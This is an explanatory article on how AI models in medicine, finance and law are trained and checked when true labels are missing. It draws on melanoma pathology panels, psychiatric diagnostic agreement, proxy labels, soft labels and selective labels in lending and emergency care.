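# Training and checking AI in medicine, finance and law when the true answers are unavailable

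## What is a ground-truth label, and why does trust in an AI system depend on it?

A ground-truth label is the correct answer for a case, as far as there is one, that developers use to train or test a machine-learning model. For a photograph of a mole, the label might be "melanoma" or "benign"; for a loan application, "repaid" or "defaulted"; for a contract clause, "enforceable" or "void". Most machine learning depends on people supplying such answers in large numbers. This is easy for pictures of cats, because anyone can recognise a cat. In medicine, finance and law it is often not possible, because experts disagree about the answer, it arrives years later, or nobody ever observes it and the records contain a substitute.

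Labels matter because most claims about how good a model is come from comparing its answers with them. When a developer reports that a system finds 80% of melanomas, the figure means that the system answered "melanoma" on 80% of the cases labeled melanoma. If the labels are wrong, the figure is probably wrong too, and readers can't tell from the figure alone.

### Three uses of a label

One case from skin-cancer research illustrates all three uses of labels: training by example, supplying a reward, and testing. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, released 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, each labeled with one of seven diagnoses. These include melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, and nevus, the ordinary mole. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model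 for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, then used these images to build a diagnostic model.

They began with training by example, or supervised learning. For each image the network outputs seven probabilities, one per diagnosis, and the training procedure computes a penalty

$$\text{loss} = -w_y \log p_y$$

where $y$ is the label, $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the labelled diagnosis, and $w_y$ is a weight that makes rare diagnoses count for more. Leaving the weight aside, a probability of 0.9 on the labelled diagnosis costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The procedure then nudges the network's internal numbers to shrink the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The label enters the formula as $y$ and nothing else marks one answer as right, so a mislabelled melanoma pushes the network the wrong way just as hard as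 a correct label would have pushed it the right way.

The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives points for them. Dermatologists set the points in a table with a row for each true diagnosis and a column for each answer the model could give, with heavier penalties for more dangerous mistakes. The label determines which row applies, so the reward can't be looked up without one.

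Other reward schemes depend on labels in the same way. *A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis* gives a reward of +1 for ending on the correct class and −1 for ending on a wrong one, with a small penalty for each extra move around the image. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Skin-R1*, trained a model that handles images and text together and gave it partial credit. An answer gets up to 0.75 for naming a diagnosis on the correct branch of a tree of diseases (more for a specific name than for a general one), 0.25 for the right category of malignancy, and 1 for using the required layout. Only the layout points can be given without a labelled diagnosis. They soon stop mattering because the method scores several answers to the same image against one another, and once all of them have the right layout, only the label-based points differ.

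Barata and colleagues tested the models on a separate set of 1,511 images, 171 of them melanomas. A diagnosis, whether from a model or a dermatologist, counted as correct if it matched the image's label. The usual measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The model trained only by example had a sensitivity for melanoma of 61.4% (105 of 171), and the reward-trained model had 79.5% (136 of 171). Average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. They also asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images with and without seeing the reward-trained model's probabilities. The dermatologists were correct 68.0% of the time without the probabilities and 79.9% of the time with them.

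### The outcome that matters and the outcome on record

Each of those 10,015 training images needed a diagnosis as its label. For more than half of the lesions, some of which appear in several images, a specialist had examined the excised tissue under a microscope (histopathology). For the others, Tschandl and colleagues accepted one of three substitutes: confocal microscopy, which images living skin at close to the scale of single cells; no change in a mole over three follow-up visits or a year and a half; or independent agreement between two of the researchers that a lesion was plainly benign. They dropped lesions with an ambiguous tissue report, such as one that favoured a mole but could not rule out an early melanoma. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it removes some of the lesions on which a doctor would most want help.

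A study's *reference standard* is the procedure whose results it treats as the truth. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, define it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. They reserve "gold standard" for one that is error-free, and few procedures qualify. *The problem with the ‘truth’* points out that the traditional standard for endometriosis is surgery, with or without tissue analysis, and that its known limitations leave developers without an obvious choice of label.

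How people apply the standard also matters. The STARD checklist has studies report whether the people applying the standard already knew the result of the test under study. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that had tested dermatologists, AI or both on new patients. All 11 used histopathology for suspected melanomas, but for benign lesions the standard varied between tissue analysis, follow-up and expert consensus. Nine did not report whether the pathologists had seen the dermatologist's diagnosis first. A pathologist who relies on that diagnosis inflates the dermatologist's score.

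Even a flawless reference standard may measure the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses $Y^*$ for the outcome that decision-makers care about but cannot observe, and $Y$ for the recorded quantity that a model predicts instead. Its examples include predicting the cost of care in place of medical need, loan default in place of creditworthiness, re-arrest in place of recidivism, and a supervisor's reviews in place of job performance. Each of these recorded quantities is a *proxy label*. Using proxies is ordinary practice, and Google's machine-learning course teaches on its *Datasets* page that direct labels are preferable but often unavailable.

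On this account, building a predictive model takes two steps. The developer first assumes some relation between $Y$ and $Y^*$ (measurement), often without stating it, and then trains a model to predict the result from the facts of the case (prediction). Testing the model on cases held back from training checks the prediction step but not the measurement step, because the data contain no $Y^*$ values to compare against.

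Suppose, for example, that all answers are yes or no, a model matches the recorded label $Y$ on 95% of cases, and $Y$ matches the true answer $Y^*$ on 85%. If the model differs from the record only where the record is right, it matches $Y^*$ on 80% of cases. If it differs only where the record is wrong, it matches $Y^*$ on 90%. The model's true accuracy is therefore between 80% and 90%, below its measured score of 95%, and depends on how often the model and the record are wrong on the same cases.

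Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what worries remain. Much would remain to worry about with melanoma, because a model that perfectly predicted the pathologist's diagnosis would still label as melanoma every diagnosed lesion that would never have harmed the patient. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the earliest, non-invasive form of the disease. Diagnoses have climbed steeply in several rich countries while deaths have barely changed, and in some settings estimates put the share of diagnoses that would never have harmed the patient above 60–80%. These population estimates vary a good deal with the method and don't identify which patients had the harmless lesions,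 which doctors can't reliably tell either.

So the choice of $Y^*$ depends on the decision being made. A doctor who wants to know what a pathologist would find in the tissue can reasonably take the pathologist's verdict as the target. A health service deciding whether to screen a whole population with AI needs to know how many deaths the screening would prevent and how many unnecessary operations it would cause. *AI Dermatology's Unfulfilled Promise* (Zeuner and Brinker, 2026) argues that studies of melanoma AI are still too focused on diagnosis to answer those questions.

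### How true labels go missing

There are five common routes, and one case can suffer from several at once.

- Experts disagree. When eight pathologists read the same slides for Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, they were unanimous on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas.
- A past decision hid the outcome. A bank never finds out whether the applicant it turned down would have repaid, a problem known as *selective labels*.
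- The outcome comes years later. In the HAM10000 collection a mole could need a year and a half of follow-up to earn the label "benign", and a death from melanoma can take far longer to appear in any record.
- Only a proxy was recorded. An insurer's database holds what each patient's care cost, and has no column for how ill the patient was.
- The label exists, or could exist, but costs too much or is confidential. The eight pathologists each read 792 slides over some eight months, which makes 6,336 expert readings for one modest dataset, and a law firm that knows how its clients' disputes ended may have no right to share the files.

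Money helps with some of these problems more than others. It can pay for more expert readings, but when experts disagree about a lesion, extra readings may only measure the disagreement more precisely. Money can't provide a repayment history for a loan that was never made.

### What "trustworthy" covers

A hospital, bank or court needs more from a model than accuracy. *Generalizing Trust* (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that true labels are inaccessible in high-stakes fields, and treats fairness, robustness and privacy separately from task performance. Adding accuracy and calibration makes five properties, and without true labels a tester can measure some of them more fully than others.

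Accuracy is the share of cases on which the model's answer matches the truth. Sensitivity and specificity are the same share calculated separately for truly positive and truly negative cases. Calculating any of these measures requires ground-truth labels or an assumption that takes their place.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the lesions to which it gives an 80% chance of melanoma, about 80% should be melanomas. Checking this requires labels too, although a tester can compute how uncertain a model is from its outputs alone. Barata and colleagues measured uncertainty using entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one diagnosis and about 2.8 bits when it is spread evenly over seven. The median rose from 0.30 bits for the example-trained model to 1.46 for the reward-trained one. To show that the lower figure reflected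 overconfidence, they had to look at the cases each model got wrong, and they needed labels to identify those cases.

Fairness has several definitions that pull apart on exactly this point. *Demographic parity* requires the model to give a positive answer at the same rate in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is group membership. No true outcome appears in the formula, so a lender can check it tonight with a list of decisions and a list of applicants' groups. But parity is often the wrong thing to want. If a disease is commoner in one group, a perfectly accurate model violates it. A natural alternative is equal sensitivity across groups, so that the model misses no larger a share of the sick in one group than in another, and that requires knowing who is sick. It also requires enough of them. The 792 lesions that Haggenmüller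 and colleagues collected at German hospitals include 15 from patients with skin type IV on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from palest to darkest, and only two of the 15 were invasive melanomas. No one can estimate a sensitivity from two cases, however good the labels.

Robustness means that performance holds up when the inputs change. The change may be innocent, as when a clinic buys a different camera or sees a different mix of patients (an out-of-distribution, or OOD, shift). It may also be deliberate, as when someone alters an image or a document to force a particular answer (an adversarial attack). Without labels, a tester can count how often a small alteration flips the model's answer, but a model that answers "benign" to everything never flips and still misses every melanoma. Measuring a drop in accuracy on new cases requires labels for those cases. Zeuner and Brinker cite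 a benchmark with many thin and non-invasive melanomas, on which competition-winning models did substantially worse than on the standard image sets. Most public datasets do not record how thick each melanoma was, so a good average score could hide this kind of weakness.

Privacy here means how well a model avoids revealing the records it was trained on. In a typical test, an attacker guesses whether a particular patient's file was in the training data. The tester needs the list of training files to score the guesses, but doesn't need to know whether the diagnoses in those files were correct. Privacy is therefore the property that a tester can measure most fully when true labels are missing.

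### What researchers use instead

Where true labels are out of reach, developers and testers work with substitutes:

- outcome data, corrected for the cases that past decisions hid or for the distance between $Y$ and $Y^*$;
- the pooled judgments of several experts, or of many cheaper and less reliable labellers;
- labels from a smaller, less capable model, in the hope that a stronger model trained on them will outperform it (*weak-to-strong generalization*);
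- a *rubric*, meaning a list of written criteria, which a language model applies as an AI grader to another model's answers;
- a model's own consistency, such as whether it reaches the same answer when it works through a question several times.

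## What is the correct label when medical experts disagree?

When the true answer is unavailable, the most familiar substitute is to ask several experts instead of one. But the experts may disagree, and then someone has to decide which label to use. The melanoma study by Haggenmüller and colleagues is a useful example because they reported how the experts voted.

### Eight pathologists and 792 lesions

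Dermatologists at eight German university hospitals had removed the lesions because they suspected melanoma or wanted to rule it out, and a local pathologist had already diagnosed each one. Haggenmüller and colleagues scanned the slides and invited 18 outside pathologists to read them. Twelve started and eight finished, with a median of 34 years' experience. They worked independently and saw basic facts such as the patient's age and the lesion's location on the body. They classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, which has grown down through the outermost layer of skin; non-invasive melanoma, which has not; nevus; or something else.

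All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%). Between five and seven agreed on another 296, and the remaining 72 had no majority.

| Final label | Lesions | All eight agreed | No majority | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 97 (49%) | 37 | 0.725 |
| Non-invasive melanoma | 73 | 10 (14%) | 6 | 0.428 |
| Nevus | 373 | 238 (64%) | 18 | 0.742 |
| Other | 147 | 79 (54%) | 11 | 0.807 |
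| All | 792 | 424 (54%) | 72 | 0.701 |

The last column corrects for luck. Two people who each call half of all lesions nevi will agree fairly often without looking at the slides, so raw agreement flatters a panel. Fleiss' kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of readers who agree, averaged over cases. Eight readers make 28 pairs, and a 5–3 split leaves 13 of them in agreement, or 46%. $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if everyone assigned categories at random, at the panel's overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the final labels are a fair guide to how often the pathologists used each category, $P_e$ here is about 33%, and the overall kappa of 0.701 means that two pathologists picked at random agreed on about 80% of lesions.

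For a single category, kappa reflects how often a second reader confirms the first reader's label. When one pathologist called a lesion an invasive melanoma, another agreed a little under 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for non-invasive melanoma.

The panel's most experienced pathologist, by years and monthly caseload, alone decided the 72 cases that had no majority. This pathologist had also diagnosed more invasive melanomas and fewer non-invasive ones than anyone else on the panel. Of the 72 cases, 37 were labeled invasive melanoma, and 34 of those were at most 1 mm thick. One person's judgment therefore determined the label for a third of the dataset's 103 invasive melanomas of that thickness.

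The panel's labels differed from the local pathologist's in 118 cases (14.9%). In the largest group, 53 lesions that local pathologists had called invasive melanoma, the panel relabelled 27 as non-invasive melanoma and 15 as nevus. All eight panellists agreed on a different diagnosis from the local one in 11 of the 118 cases. The panel was divided in the other 107, where five votes to three, or the arbiter's vote alone, could be enough to overrule the local diagnosis.

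### Why experts disagree

Some cases lie on a continuum, and labeling them means choosing where to divide it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count when they suspect certain blood cancers. The cells vary greatly in appearance, and trained pathologists' counts can differ enough to matter for the patient. Pathologists also disagree about moles and melanomas, especially in the middle of the range. Greco and colleagues cite a large study in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis for 92% of benign moles, 25% of moderately abnormal ones, 40% of severely abnormal moles and non-invasive melanomas, 43% of the earliest invasive melanomas and 72% of more advanced ones.

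Pathologists often recognize when a lesion is borderline. In *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* (Katz, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021), five to nine pathologists read each of 217 lesions and rated their own confidence. Their confidence was lowest in the class with the least agreement.

Missing information is easier to fix. The German panel saw slides with one standard stain, but had no photographs of the lesion on the skin and no immunohistochemistry (extra stains that mark particular proteins). One hospital routinely used such extra stains on suspicious lesions and required a second pathologist for any diagnosis of melanoma. The panel disagreed with that hospital in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17–20% for the other large contributors. This is only one hospital, but the result suggests that better information and a second reader help.

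*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) tested six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience on 270 skin images. A set of neural networks had all misclassified 190 of the images and all classified the other 80 correctly. Agreement among the dermatologists, measured by kappa, was 0.456 on the correctly classified images and 0.275 on the misclassified ones. Their agreement with the dataset's labels fell further, from 0.61 to 0.08. Wrong labels could account for some of that second drop, since a network that classifies a mislabeled image correctly is counted as wrong. But they can't explain why the dermatologists, who never saw the labels, agreed less with one another. Poor photographs explain part of the difficulty, though the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as too blurred or poor to diagnose.

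Diagnostic definitions also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* (Elder, 2024) describes a study in which pathologists re-read 20-year-old slides without knowing the original diagnosis. They classified about a third of the lesions once called atypical or dysplastic nevi as melanomas. The tissue was the same, so the threshold for diagnosing melanoma had moved. The threshold also varies with training. Greco and colleagues report that specialists in skin pathology tend to give more serious diagnoses than general pathologists looking at the same lesions.

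### Psychiatry

Doctors outside pathology disagree too. Those who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI's HealthBench test disagreed with one another, and psychiatrists, who can't check a diagnosis against a biopsy, have worried about disagreement for decades. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and chose from 30 diagnoses. Everyone assigned a case read the same account, so differences in interviewing can't explain any disagreement.

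Two doctors reading the same case agreed 54.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore (0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or 0.48. This measure is similar to kappa but can be used when doctors don't all read the same cases. Neither seniority nor years of experience made a significant difference.

The average combines two very different groups of cases. For the bipolar case, 94% of doctors gave the reference diagnosis, and for the obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) case 92% did, but for the three schizophrenia cases only 37% to 54% did. The errors also tended toward particular diagnoses. In one schizophrenia case, more doctors chose OCD (41%) than schizophrenia (37%). Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors focused on the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones, which take precedence under the diagnostic manual's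 rules. The researchers set the reference diagnoses by consensus and had senior psychiatrists review them, but describe these diagnoses as informed points of comparison and not as ground truth.

An alpha of 0.48 is probably low for psychiatry as a whole, because four of the nine cases came from the schizophrenia spectrum, which is known to be hard to diagnose. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies and found kappas from 0.60 for post-traumatic stress disorder to 0.73 for OCD, with wide variation between studies.

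Kappa values are more informative than the adjectives attached to them, because the standards for those adjectives vary. In the 1970s, researchers called agreement on psychiatric diagnoses satisfactory only if kappa was above 0.7. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, anything from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good".

### Why agreement would not be enough

Even if the eight pathologists had agreed on every lesion, their labels would still fall short of a gold standard, according to the argument in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019). Patients and doctors care about how a tumour will develop, and whether it will cause symptoms or death if nobody treats it. The pathologist's label is based on how cells and tissue look at one moment, which the passage quoted by Healthcare IT News calls a "static observation".

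Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. *Lost in digitization* explains that this differs from a false positive because the abnormality meets the pathological criteria.

Adamson and Welch argue that a model trained on pathologists' labels learns to find whatever pathologists call cancer, including harmless lesions. It will apply the label more consistently than people do, but it does not learn which tumours go on to kill. They also expect AI to make reading slides faster and cheaper, so doctors will examine more tissue and find more harmless lesions. In *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, they add that a system which picks up subtler irregularities on mammograms will send more borderline tissue to pathologists. These last two claims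 are predictions about how hospitals will behave, and a hospital that used the same model to avoid biopsies could instead examine less tissue and find fewer harmless lesions.

The premise about harmless lesions has good support for melanoma. Greco and colleagues cite Danish registry data in which diagnoses of non-invasive melanoma rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019. Biopsies also rose steeply, while deaths from melanoma stayed flat. Elder describes 161 patients whose melanomas had not reached the growth phase that produces metastases. Their ten-year survival was 100%.

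One objection is that surgeons removed these lesions, which may have saved the patients. Elder replies that screening always misses some lesions, so if most of the newly found ones were dangerous, similar lesions that went unfound should have increased deaths. This argument is persuasive about the lesions as a group, but it doesn't help a pathologist judge a particular one. Extra laboratory tests may not help much either, since Elder notes that researchers have mostly checked the newer markers against expert diagnosis, not deaths. Such tests could make pathologists agree more often without showing which lesions are dangerous.

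Gonzalez, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees*, defend the pathologists' labels. They argue that pathologists write the diagnostic criteria for other pathologists to apply, using features they can see, so no authority is better than expert opinion on whether a piece of tissue meets those criteria, and consensus diagnoses are reasonable to train on. This seems right, and Adamson and Welch could accept it. The two sides disagree about which question the model will be used to answer in practice. For deciding whom to treat, a label based on these criteria is only a proxy, and Gonzalez and colleagues point out that other researchers have instead trained models to predict prognosis using follow-up data.

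Adamson and Welch propose adding a third category. A diverse panel would read each biopsy, and the label would be "cancer" or "not cancer" if the panel was unanimous and "disagreement" otherwise. A model could then learn to recognise disputed cases. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* suggests that pathologists might look again at these cases and oncologists might treat them more conservatively.

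A grey-area category has two problems. First, its size depends on the size of the panel. If each reader has an independent 3% chance of dissenting on a clear case, three readers will agree unanimously on 91% of clear cases and eight readers on 78%. Second, the category only captures disagreement about appearance, so a harmless lesion that looks like melanoma to everyone is still labelled "cancer". Adamson and Welch believe that patients whose pathologists disagree can expect to do better. This is plausible, but only follow-up could confirm it.

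Katz and colleagues prefer to group lesions by the treatment each one needs, from nothing further to wide excision. Two pathologists who use different names for a lesion but would treat it the same way then count as agreeing. This removes disputes about names, but pathologists still disagree about borderline lesions. In the class that needs a narrow excision, only 50.8% of individual readings matched the majority.

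### Choosing a label anyway

Most developers still need one label per case, and they usually get it by majority vote. Voting assumes that experts' mistakes are mostly independent and so cancel out. In two of Boberg and colleagues' nine cases, the most popular answer was not the reference diagnosis, and with around 200 doctors per case, recruiting more would only have made that result more certain. Statistical methods that give reliable labellers more weight can improve on a simple vote, but they also have trouble when most people make the same mistake. Voting also needs a rule for ties (Katz and colleagues chose the more serious diagnosis), and the final label doesn't show how close the vote was. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that agreement by two of three experts produces the same label as agreement by all three, although the two results convey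 very different information.

In adjudication, experts discuss a case until they agree, which lets one expert show the others what they missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied it for diabetic eye disease in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*. They observed that people usually accept full consensus as the best standard, although few had compared the ways of reaching it. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of radiologists discussed chest X-rays on which they had disagreed, and settled 88% of the disagreements within two rounds. The number of positive findings rose for every condition except edema (fluid in the lungs), by between 8% and 66% in one of the two panels. This could mean that one reader had spotted something faint and pointed it out, or that more confident readers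 won the arguments, and the final label doesn't show which happened. Adjudication also takes more expert time than voting, and it loses the first, independent opinions unless someone records them.

A senior arbiter is quicker and always produces an answer. Using one assumes that more experienced doctors are more accurate, or at least have a sensible threshold for diagnosis. Greco and colleagues report that skin pathologists with heavier caseloads tend to give more severe diagnoses. Choosing the arbiter partly by caseload, as the German study did, may therefore set a low threshold for melanoma in the cases where the threshold matters most.

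Following patients up comes closest to measuring the outcome Adamson and Welch care about. *Survival in patients diagnosed with melanoma in situ* compared 7,963 Swedes who had non-invasive melanoma with 39,662 people of the same age, sex and county. After ten years, 77% of the patients were alive, against 72% of the comparison group. Other differences between the groups probably explain this gap. The patients were better off and had fewer other illnesses, and people who get their moles checked probably look after themselves in other ways too. *Characteristics and overall survival in patients with T1 melanoma* found a similar result for thin invasive melanomas. During the study, 13% of patients and 13% of matched comparators died, though a small number of deaths from melanoma might not show up in these totals.

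Labelling cases by their later outcomes works only if treatment did not change those outcomes. Surgeons remove nearly every lesion that a pathologist calls melanoma, so the records don't show what those lesions would have done if left alone. Waiting ten years for a label also means training on decade-old cases.

The remaining option is to keep the spread of opinions as the label, often called a soft label. If five of eight pathologists say "invasive" and three say "non-invasive", the label is 0.625 and 0.375, and the training penalty becomes

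$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of experts who chose diagnosis $k$ and $p_k$ is the model's probability for it. The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the panel's shares. A majority label for the same lesion would push the model towards complete certainty that it was invasive. Testing can use the spread too, since there are versions of the standard accuracy measures that accept probabilities as labels.

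Using soft labels assumes that disagreement among the experts reflects the case and not the choice of panel. Small panels measure disagreement crudely, since three readers answering yes or no can produce only four values. Large panels are expensive, and *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) proposes training a model to predict the disagreement, because collecting several opinions on every new case is often infeasible. Soft labels are also easy to misread. A label of 0.625 for melanoma means that five of eight experts would call the lesion melanoma, not that it has a 62.5% chance of spreading, and a doctor still has to decide whether to operate.

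Keeping every expert's individual reading seems best for a dataset that has to serve several purposes, because a developer can later compute a vote or a soft label from the readings but can't recover the readings from a vote. The EU AI Act requires high-quality data for diagnostic AI but, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* observes, does not specify what quality means when the labels are inherently ambiguous.

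### Where experts do agree

Much of medicine is less contentious than early melanoma. For *The SALV-Dataset Registry*, a collection of salivary gland tumours, experts reviewed 685 original diagnoses and changed 43, a kappa of 0.89. Only 11 tumours were reclassified between benign and malignant, and some of the 43 changes were made because the tumour type was not yet in the official classification at the original diagnosis. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, three senior radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs agreed with a kappa of 0.884. Even in the German melanoma study, at least five of the eight pathologists agreed on 90.9% of lesions, and all eight agreed on most of the invasive melanomas thicker than 1 mm.

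Testing only on cases where experts agree is enough for some uses, such as moving scans with obvious clots to the front of a hospital's queue or checking that a system never misses a thick melanoma. It works less well for screening, because most of the melanomas screening finds are thin or non-invasive, and experts disagree about those more often. A developer who drops the disputed lesions from a screening test will get a better score because the test is easier than the task the system will have to do.

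## How can a model learn when past decisions hid the outcome?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan. The bank lends to 600, of whom 30 (5%) default. It rejects the other 400, of whom 80 (20%) would have defaulted. If it had lent to all 1,000, 11% would have defaulted. A model trained on the bank's repayment records learns only from the 600 people who got loans, but the bank will use it on everyone who applies.

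Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied the same pattern in health care, insurance and criminal justice. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, expressed the consequence as probabilities. The bank wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance of default given the applicant's file. Its records let it estimate $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, where $D=1$ means that a loan officer approved the loan. Testing the model on held-out loans doesn't reveal the difference, because an officer approved those loans too.

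### Why reweighting can fail

The usual statistical correction uses accepted applicants to represent similar rejected ones. Suppose 500 applicants have a steady income and 500 have an irregular one. The bank accepts everyone with a steady income, of whom 2% default, and 100 people with an irregular income, of whom 20% default. It therefore sees 30 defaults in 600 loans. Because the bank accepted one in five applicants with an irregular income, the correction counts each of them five times. Their 20 defaults become 100, and adding the 10 from the steady-income group gives 110 defaults in 1,000 applicants. This is the correct rate if the rejected applicants would also have defaulted 20% of the time.

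The correction works here because the bank picked its 100 irregular earners for reasons unrelated to repayment. Now suppose all 1,000 files look alike and the loan officers made their decisions after unrecorded phone calls. They turned down people who sounded evasive about their debts, and they were often right. Judging by the files alone, everyone had a 60% chance of acceptance, so everyone gets the same weight and the corrected rate is still 5%.

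In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) state the condition that the phone calls violate. Let $X$ be the recorded facts and $U$ the facts that officers used but didn't record. Among people with the same $X$ and $U$, the decision is independent of the outcome, so an analyst who had both could use them to reweight the data. An analyst who has only $X$ gets a biased answer, no matter how many loans the bank adds to the data.

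Reweighting also requires people with known outcomes who resemble those whose outcomes are hidden. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that New Hampshire defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, which could leave no comparable released defendants. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, expect this problem to be common in medicine, where a patient either has the symptoms that call for a test or doesn't. Even when some comparable people are accepted, the estimate can be unstable if they are few. With a 1% acceptance rate, each accepted applicant represents 100 applicants, so a single default can change the estimate substantially.

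### Late, blocked and confidential outcomes in finance

Even the 600 accepted loans don't have labels right away. Lenders commonly count a borrower as in default after 90 days of missed payments, and they may watch a loan for a year or two before calling it good. If 100 of 1,000 loans will default at an even pace over two years, the records show only 25 defaults after six months. A developer who labels the other 975 as good at that point mislabels 75 of them.

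Waiting two years corrects the labels but, as with melanoma follow-up, leaves only old cases to train on. Survival models are a reasonable compromise. They treat a young loan as "no default so far" and use older loans to estimate its later risk of default. This assumes that new borrowers will default at the same pace as earlier ones, which is not true in a recession.

When a bank lets a fraudulent card payment through, it usually finds out weeks or months later, once the cardholder notices and complains. When it blocks a payment, no charge appears on the statement, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Some customers call to say that the payment was theirs, but if nobody calls, the payer may have been a thief or a customer who then paid another way. If the bank labels every blocked payment as fraud, it trains its next model on the previous model's predictions instead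 of confirmed outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a deployed prediction system changes decisions and therefore the outcomes on record.

Outcomes are even harder to learn in money laundering cases. Monitoring software flags a pattern of transfers, and an analyst either closes the alert or reports it to the authorities. The authorities rarely tell the bank the outcome, and secrecy rules stop the bank from telling the customer, or most researchers, that a report exists. So the usual training label is whether an analyst filed a report, which is a proxy for laundering. Laundering that never triggers an alert is either unlabeled or labeled as innocent.

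Researchers have therefore built simulated transaction data. In *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, Altman and colleagues (2023) programmed a virtual economy of people, companies and banks, some of whom launder money. Because the program generates the laundering, it can label every illicit transfer, including those that no real bank would have caught. It can also show transfers across many banks, whereas a real bank sees only its own.

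The simulated launderers, however, do only what the programmers thought of. A developer can compare simulated payments with real ones on features such as amounts and timing, but can't compare the laundering, because labels for real laundering are missing. A detector may also learn quirks of the simulator. Simulated data seem most useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions. For example, a researcher can hide some labels and see whether a proposed remedy recovers them. A high score on simulated data is weak evidence about how much real laundering a bank would catch.

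### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

In medicine, a patient whom a doctor sends home without a test is like the rejected applicant. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. The tests were stress tests, which examine the heart under exertion, and catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube to the heart's arteries. They trained a model to predict from a patient's records whether testing would find a blockage worth treating, but only tested patients had that label.

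They first looked at tested patients whom the model rated as low risk. Few of these tests led to useful treatment, so doctors were testing people who had little to gain. Hidden labels don't affect this part of the study, because all of these patients had test results.

Untested patients with a high predicted risk were harder to judge. Their doctors might have noticed something reassuring that they didn't record, just as the loan officers learned something on the phone. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for outcomes that were recorded whether or not a patient was tested. Later medical records and death records showed that many high-risk untested patients went on to suffer serious heart problems or die.

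The researchers also used a natural experiment. Doctors test more patients on some emergency shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived on shifts with more testing were less likely to die afterwards, while the average patient gained little. This is good evidence that doctors were missing people who needed a test, though it assumes that those shifts did not also have better care in other ways. The later outcomes are a rougher label than a test result, since a blocked artery may cause no trouble for months and a death may have another cause.

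### Recovery that nobody could observe

This approach fails when the decision brings about the later outcome. Many patients who survive a cardiac arrest are still in a coma when they reach hospital, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. A model that counts each of these deaths as a failure to recover partly learns to predict when life support will be withdrawn. If doctors then rely on its forecasts, their decisions can make the forecasts come true.

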